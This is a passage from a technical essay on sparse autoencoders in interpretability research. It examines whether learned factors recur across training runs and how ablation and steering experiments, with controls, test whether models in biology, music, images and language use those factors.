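Allowing negative coefficients without the other changes improved stability the most, but slightly increased the error. The full version had the lowest error, but it was less stable than plain TopK by both measures in the table. On artificial data with independent features, it had raised the cosine from 0.606 to 0.999. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real embeddings gets stuck in different imperfect solutions, which a better encoder alone doesn't prevent.

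Peng and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy: training larger dictionaries on more data with a suitable sparsity. They prove that, under their assumptions, even a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones. A feature is recovered if it occurs often enough compared with all the features that don't fit, combined. The proof doesn't establish how large the margin must be, so it can't be used to certify any particular factor.

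To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 factors on two models that produce one embedding per text. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, but both results can be true because the first is a share of the small dictionary and the second is a share of the larger ones. For example, if the same 3,000 common factors return every time, they make up 73% of a dictionary of 4,096 but only 2% of one with 131,072. The rest of the large dictionary may consist of rare factors that change with the seed. Peng and colleagues varied size and data rather than the seed alone, so their results don't show how stable those rare factors are.

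### Why a factor that returns may still be wrong

Principal component analysis has no random start, so running it again on the same embeddings gives the same axes, apart from their signs. Few researchers would take this stability as proof that the model represents its concepts along those axes.

SAEs can likewise make the same mistake in every run. Absorption, and the mixing of features when too few factors are active, come from the training objective, which doesn't change between runs. The high stability of SAEs trained with an L1 penalty in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that their factors are more accurate than those of TopK SAEs. They may be stable only because the penalty leaves fewer solutions.

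Changing more than the seed is a stricter test. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 factors on different collections of text, and 26% to 59% of the directions matched between them. At most 15% of principal components matched, and usually about 1%. A factor that returns when the data change is less likely to be an accident of one collection. It could still be a product of the sparsity rule, so researchers also need to check whether it returns with a different rule and a different number of active factors.

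A factor that fails to return may still be real. It may be one of several good ways to divide a plane, or a rare feature that only some runs had room for, like the one for Supreme Court citations. For SynFlowNet, a sensible next step would be to check which molecules activate the ten or so factors that do return. If the halogen and boron detectors aren't among those factors, one could look in the other four dictionaries for factors that are active on the same molecules as the detectors.

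## Changing a factor to see whether the model uses it

A sparse autoencoder can find the same factor from every seed even if the model doesn't use it, like the low-salt direction in the recipe example. To test whether the model uses a factor, researchers change it and measure the effect. How much they learn depends on how much of the model runs after the change.

The weakest test doesn't run the model at all. Researchers remove the factor from the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and apply a probe p that they trained earlier. If c is the factor's coefficient and d its direction, then

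effect on the probe = p(x̂ − cd) − p(x̂)

This shows whether the factor carries information that the probe reads. A stronger test removes the factor from the embedding x and lets the model's remaining layers, F, finish their computation:

effect on the output = F(x − cd) − F(x)

This shows whether later layers depend on the factor for that input. In steering, researchers instead add the factor's direction at a chosen strength s while the model generates:

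x′ = x + sd

Steering can show that a direction changes what the model produces, even where the factor is normally inactive. But adding too much of the direction may create embeddings that the model never computes by itself, so the result may differ from what the factor does in normal use. Removing a factor usually changes the embedding less, but it can fail to reveal that the model uses the factor if another one carries similar information. For example, if a general halogen factor and a chlorine factor are both active on a molecule, removing one may barely change the output because later layers can still use the other.

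### SynFlowNet: removal without generation

A S and colleagues applied the probe test to the 1,024-factor dictionary. They removed one factor at a time and divided the drop in R² for its target property by the average drop for the other properties. In the interventions with substantial effects, this ratio ranged from 8 to 23. One other intervention had a ratio of 44, but it lowered the target's R² by only 0.014. Two of the larger interventions lowered the target's R² by 1.67 and 2.20, with ratios of 23 and 18.

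R² can't be higher than 1, so a fall of 2.20 leaves it below −1, much worse than guessing the average for every molecule. This doesn't mean that the factor held all the information about the property. A factor with the same coefficient on every molecule would carry no information about how molecules differ, yet removing it would shift every prediction by the same amount and could lower R² by any amount. This problem matters most for broad factors, and setting the coefficient to its average instead of zero would avoid it.

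For a linear probe with weights w, removing the factor changes the prediction by −c(w·d), so anyone with the probe and the dictionary can calculate the effect without intervening. A S and colleagues had ranked factors by their weights in linear probes. If they took the factors for this test from those rankings, as seems likely, part of the specificity follows from that choice.

The ratios don't show how SynFlowNet generates molecules. The researchers trained the probes, and the generator may not use the directions that the probes use. A S and colleagues did not rerun generation, and they do not claim that the factors can steer it. Because the checkpoint is lost, testing whether the generator uses the factors would require training a new SynFlowNet and a new dictionary. Researchers could then remove a chlorine factor at each step and check whether the probabilities of the next reaction and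 building block change.

### Two controls for removal

When the model does run, the SAE's reconstruction error can distort the result. If e is the error, then x = x̂ + e. Researchers who replace the embedding with the edited reconstruction give the model

x̂ − cd = x − e − cd

so the model loses e as well as the factor. The error can easily be the larger loss. At layer 11 of the cell model Geneformer, the dictionary explains about 82% of the variance with 32 active factors. If these were at right angles and contributed equally, each would account for about 2.6% of the variance, compared with 18% for the error.

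The best remedy is to add the reconstruction error back, which gives x − cd. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) does this by decoding the coefficients twice, with and without the factor, and adding only the difference to the original embedding. Another option is to compare two runs that both use the reconstruction, but then the embeddings in both runs contain the error.

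The same problem affects probes, since SynFlowNet's reconstruction lowers the flexibility score before anyone removes a factor. A S and colleagues evidently measured effects relative to the reconstruction, because the average damage to the other properties was only about 0.0003 when the ratio was 44.

The second control is a change of equal size in a random direction. Almost any change to an embedding affects the output, and larger changes usually affect it more. Researchers should therefore compute F(x − cr) − F(x), where r is a random direction of length one and c is the factor's coefficient on each input. This changes the same inputs by the same amounts as removing the factor. If it affects the output as much as removing the factor does, the experiment gives no reason to think that the factor's direction matters.

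### Geneformer's factors

Kendiukhov ran the stronger test on 50 well-annotated factors from Geneformer's layer 11, using 200 cells for each. After removing a factor, Kendiukhov ran the remaining six layers and measured the change in the model's output scores. The specificity ratio is the average change for genes in the factor's database annotation divided by the average change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.4. The ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 factors and exceeded 10 for six.

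The highest ratio, 114.5, belongs to a factor labelled as negative regulation of cell differentiation. Removing it changed the scores of the annotated genes by an average of −0.208 and those of the others by +0.002. These averages combine positive and negative changes, so large changes among the other genes could cancel out and inflate the ratio. A factor for the mitotic spindle had a ratio of only 7.6 but a far larger effect on its annotated genes, −2.8. Kendiukhov also reports that the average effect on annotated genes over all 50 factors was 23 times the average effect on other genes, but the spindle factor alone accounts for nearly half of the effect on annotated genes.

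A more basic problem is that Kendiukhov compared annotated genes with other genes, but didn't compare removing the factor with removing a random direction. Each factor is active on only some genes, and its annotation comes from the 20 genes on which it is strongest, so removing it changes the embeddings of those genes most. A gene's output probably depends heavily on its own embedding, so removing a random direction from the same genes might also affect the annotated genes most. The experiment also replaced the whole embedding with the edited reconstruction, so if Kendiukhov measured the changes relative to the untouched model, they include the effect of the reconstruction error.

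The same test found nothing in scGPT, where the median ratio was 0.98 and none of the 50 factors had a ratio above 2. However, Kendiukhov hadn't saved the cells' gene activity levels, which scGPT normally receives as input, and gave every gene a value of 1 instead. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model uses its factors.

In the circuit-tracing study, which adds the error back, Kendiukhov removed 120 factors from four of Geneformer's layers, one at a time, and recorded which factors in later layers changed. This produced 52,116 links that met the threshold for size and consistency. In 80% of them, removing the earlier factor weakened the later one. Kendiukhov calls these links inhibitory, although a factor whose removal weakens another would normally count as supporting it.

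The number of links is hard to interpret. The effect size is the average change divided by its standard deviation across cells, so a tiny change that is nearly the same in every cell counts as a large effect. Without also removing random directions for comparison, we can't tell how many of the 52,116 links depend on the particular factors and how many would appear after any small change to the embedding.

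### A useful factor with the wrong label

Removing a factor can show that Geneformer uses it, but not that its biological label is correct. Kendiukhov compared the factors with laboratory experiments in which researchers had silenced one gene at a time in leukaemia cells. The comparison covered 100 genes, with 20 cells for each. Forty-eight of the genes code for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down and are unrelated to SAE factors.

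Silencing changed at least one SAE factor for 92 of the 100 genes, with an average of about 2.5 SAE factors per gene. For each of the 48 transcription factors, Kendiukhov then checked whether the SAE factors that changed were strongest on genes that transcription factor is known to control. This was true for only 3 of them.

To see whether the dictionary was at fault, Kendiukhov trained another one on cells from several tissues. The new dictionary succeeded for 5 of the 48, none of which were among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself lacks the regulatory knowledge. I think the test is too weak to establish that, because it used few cells and few responding factors, and the database of known targets is incomplete. But the test also provides no good evidence that the model has such knowledge, since two or three of the 48 would pass by chance if each comparison used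 the usual 5% threshold.

A larger comparison in the circuit-tracing study supports the same conclusion. Kendiukhov used the links between factors to predict how silencing one gene would affect another, for 282,250 pairs of genes. The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes was 0.038. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responsive genes than expected, but about 30 would pass that threshold by chance.

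These results can be true even if Geneformer depends on its factors. Suppose gene C turns on both A and B in dividing cells, while A has no effect on B. A model trained to fill in masked genes can predict A and B from each other because they are active together, so it may represent them with one factor. Researchers might label this factor "genes controlled by A". Removing it would make the model worse at predicting B, which could be mistaken for evidence that A controls B, but silencing A in a real cell would leave B unchanged. The test would show that the model uses the factor, but "genes active in dividing cells" would be a more accurate label.

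### Steering music, images and proteins

Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen by adding a factor's direction to the embedding throughout generation, at a strength equal to the factor's highest activation in its top examples. They always used the prompt "Simple melody". They counted the steering as successful when the steered music was more similar to the factor's top ten clips than the unsteered music was, as measured by the audio model CLAP.

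Full-strength steering brought the music closer to the factor's examples for 268 of 1,071 factors (25%), ranging from 15% to 35% depending on the dictionary. If steering had been as likely to raise the similarity as to lower it, about half would have improved. Steering therefore often took the music further from the examples, perhaps because such a strong push damages the sound. Weaker pushes might have worked for more factors, but this comparison didn't test them.

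People could hear the effect of steering the factors that responded best. Singh and colleagues took the 50 most steerable factors and played ten listeners ten sets of clips each. Each set had an example of the target sound and three candidates: unsteered music, music steered with the factor, and music steered with a random direction of equal size. Listeners matched the factor's version to the target in 66 of 100 cases, and each of the other two in 17. Because the random direction did no better than no steering, the size of the change can't explain the result. The test shows that some factors are steerable, but these 50 are less than 5% of those tested, so it doesn't show that such factors are typical.

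Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark for editing images with SDXL Turbo. They generate two images from the same noise and two nearly identical prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, and use another model to find the animal in each. Then they generate the bunny image again, subtracting some of its factors inside the animal's outline and adding some of the pig's. A good edit makes the image match the pig prompt better while changing the rest of the image as little as possible. The benchmark has 296 pairs in nine categories, such as changing a colour or adding an object.

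The two baselines were the same kind of edit made with neurons, and a simple form of steering that transfers the whole difference between the two images' embeddings. Surkov and colleagues plot how well the edited image matches the new prompt against how much it differs from the original, and they don't give a success rate. For the same amount of change, the SAE factors gave a better match than both baselines in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved to another part of the image instead of disappearing.

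Simple steering was also highly effective. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more factors, the SAE edits became more like simple steering, apart from the reconstruction error. The advantage of the SAE is therefore that researchers can transfer only part of the difference. The benchmark provides little evidence about any single factor, because it doesn't compare the factors with random directions and an edit can involve many factors at once.

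The choice of factors also affects which parts of the model seem important. Most edits of colour, material, background and style used factors from the block associated with colour and texture. Few used factors from the composition block, although it had strong effects when the team edited images by hand. The paired images shared their noise and most of their prompt, so their composition probably differed too little for composition factors to be selected.

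Steering with many factors at once is harder. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026), Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues studied a generator of protein segments that don't fold into a fixed shape. For each of eight design tasks, they chose the 30 factors most associated with a function, such as belonging to the nuclear pore, the channel into a cell's nucleus. They steered by adding up the 30 directions and scaling the sum to a chosen size. The resulting sequences activated an average of 24% of the 30 factors, not much more than the 21% in natural sequences with the function.

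Part of the difficulty is that changing many factors together gives each only a small push. If 30 directions of length one are at right angles to each other, their sum has length √30, or about 5.5, so rescaling the sum to length one leaves each factor with a push of only 0.18. Increasing the total strength gives each factor a larger push, but also moves the embedding further from normal. Liu and colleagues had to discard the strongest settings when those settings made the sequences too repetitive.

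They then used reinforcement learning to change the generator, rewarding it for sequences that activate the 30 factors when the original model reads them. This raised the average to 90%. For the nuclear pore, a separate predictor scored these sequences 0.84, steered sequences 0.33 and natural sequences 0.42. A generator can therefore learn to produce combinations of factors that steering can't. If steering fails to produce a property, this may be a limitation of adding directions rather than evidence that the factors are meaningless.

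### Easy to name, hard to steer with

A factor's name comes from the inputs that activate it, but the effect of steering with it depends on how later layers use its direction. A factor might activate on every mention of cake, yet steering with it might not make the model more likely to write about cake.

In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering methods for language models on their AxBench benchmark and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Simple ways to steer a model include asking for the concept in the prompt, or adding the average difference between embeddings of texts with and without it. These methods require a known concept, so AxBench doesn't test whether SAEs can find new concepts.

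AxBench asks a language model to rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes the score 0. An answer that repeats "cake" without making sense therefore scores 0, as does a good answer that never mentions cake.

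In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this score to check whether SAEs with more interpretable factors are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five sparsity rules and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with automatic naming scores.

Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings was 0.298. This is the share of pairs of SAEs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The coefficient was highest (0.54) at the lowest L0 and slightly negative at the two highest L0s. Interpretability is thus a weak guide to steering, and it may not help at all when many factors are active.

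In reply to the earlier negative results, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in a 2025 paper that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". Their method reads a factor's direction directly as an output to find the tokens it should favour, then amplifies the factor and checks whether those tokens become more likely. A factor passes if the increase is large, regardless of which inputs activate it.

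Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, which doesn't depend on the factor's meaning. They amplify a factor and record the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, −ln p falls by 0.59. They then look for the factors that cause the largest changes in either direction. The table compares the average steering scores, out of 2.

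| Factors used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by effect on expected tokens | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods help considerably, which supports the reply. Wang and colleagues report that their method improves on the earlier one by 52.52%, but that figure appears to be the difference in percentage points between the two methods' average gains over no selection, about 128% for theirs and about 75% for the earlier one. In the table, their scores are 13% to 41% higher than the earlier method's. They also tried several groups of factors for each SAE and kept the one with the best steering score, which favors groups that did well by luck.

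Even the best average is about 0.4 out of 2. The comparison doesn't include prompting or other simple methods, so it doesn't show that well-chosen factors can work as well as those methods. Selecting factors also limits which concepts one can steer towards, because the factor for the desired concept may not be among those that work.

After selection by confidence, the coefficient between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs steer best when one uses their most effective factors. They may be right, but steering scores are also noisier with fewer factors, and noise alone would weaken the relationship.

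### Why a successful edit doesn't identify a unit

Even when steering works and a random direction fails, the factor may not be one of the model's own units. Suppose a model has a unit for French, with direction f. Many other directions have a cosine of 0.5 with f. A push along any of them raises the reading for French half as much as an equal push along f, so doubling the strength gives the same result. Comparing the factor with a random direction is a much weaker test. In MusicGen's 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with f, so a push along it would need to be about 45 times as strong as one along f to give the same result.

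The direction that steers best may not be a unit either. Suppose the model also has a unit for cooking, with direction g at right angles to f, and its tendency to write French recipes depends on the sum of the two readings. A push of length 1 along either f or g raises the sum by 1, while a push of the same length along the mixture (f + g)/√2 raises it by about 1.41. Researchers looking for the direction that best steers the model toward French recipes would therefore choose the mixture, even though the model has no unit for it. This helps explain why the soft-frozen dictionaries for Gemma could score as well on editing as trained ones, even though their directions had to stay close to random starting points.

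A stricter test would compare the factor with similar directions, not only random ones. These could include its closest match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, its mixtures with neighbouring factors, and the average difference between embeddings with and without the intended property. Researchers would scale each direction to change that property by the same amount, then measure what else changes. If the factor has clearly fewer side effects than the other directions, that is better evidence that the model treats it as separate.

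Researchers can also remove the part of a direction that might explain its effect. Chanin and colleagues did this with Gemma's *short* factor and traced its effect to the S direction it had absorbed. Without that control, someone who saw only the effect on the letter S might have labelled the factor "starts with S".
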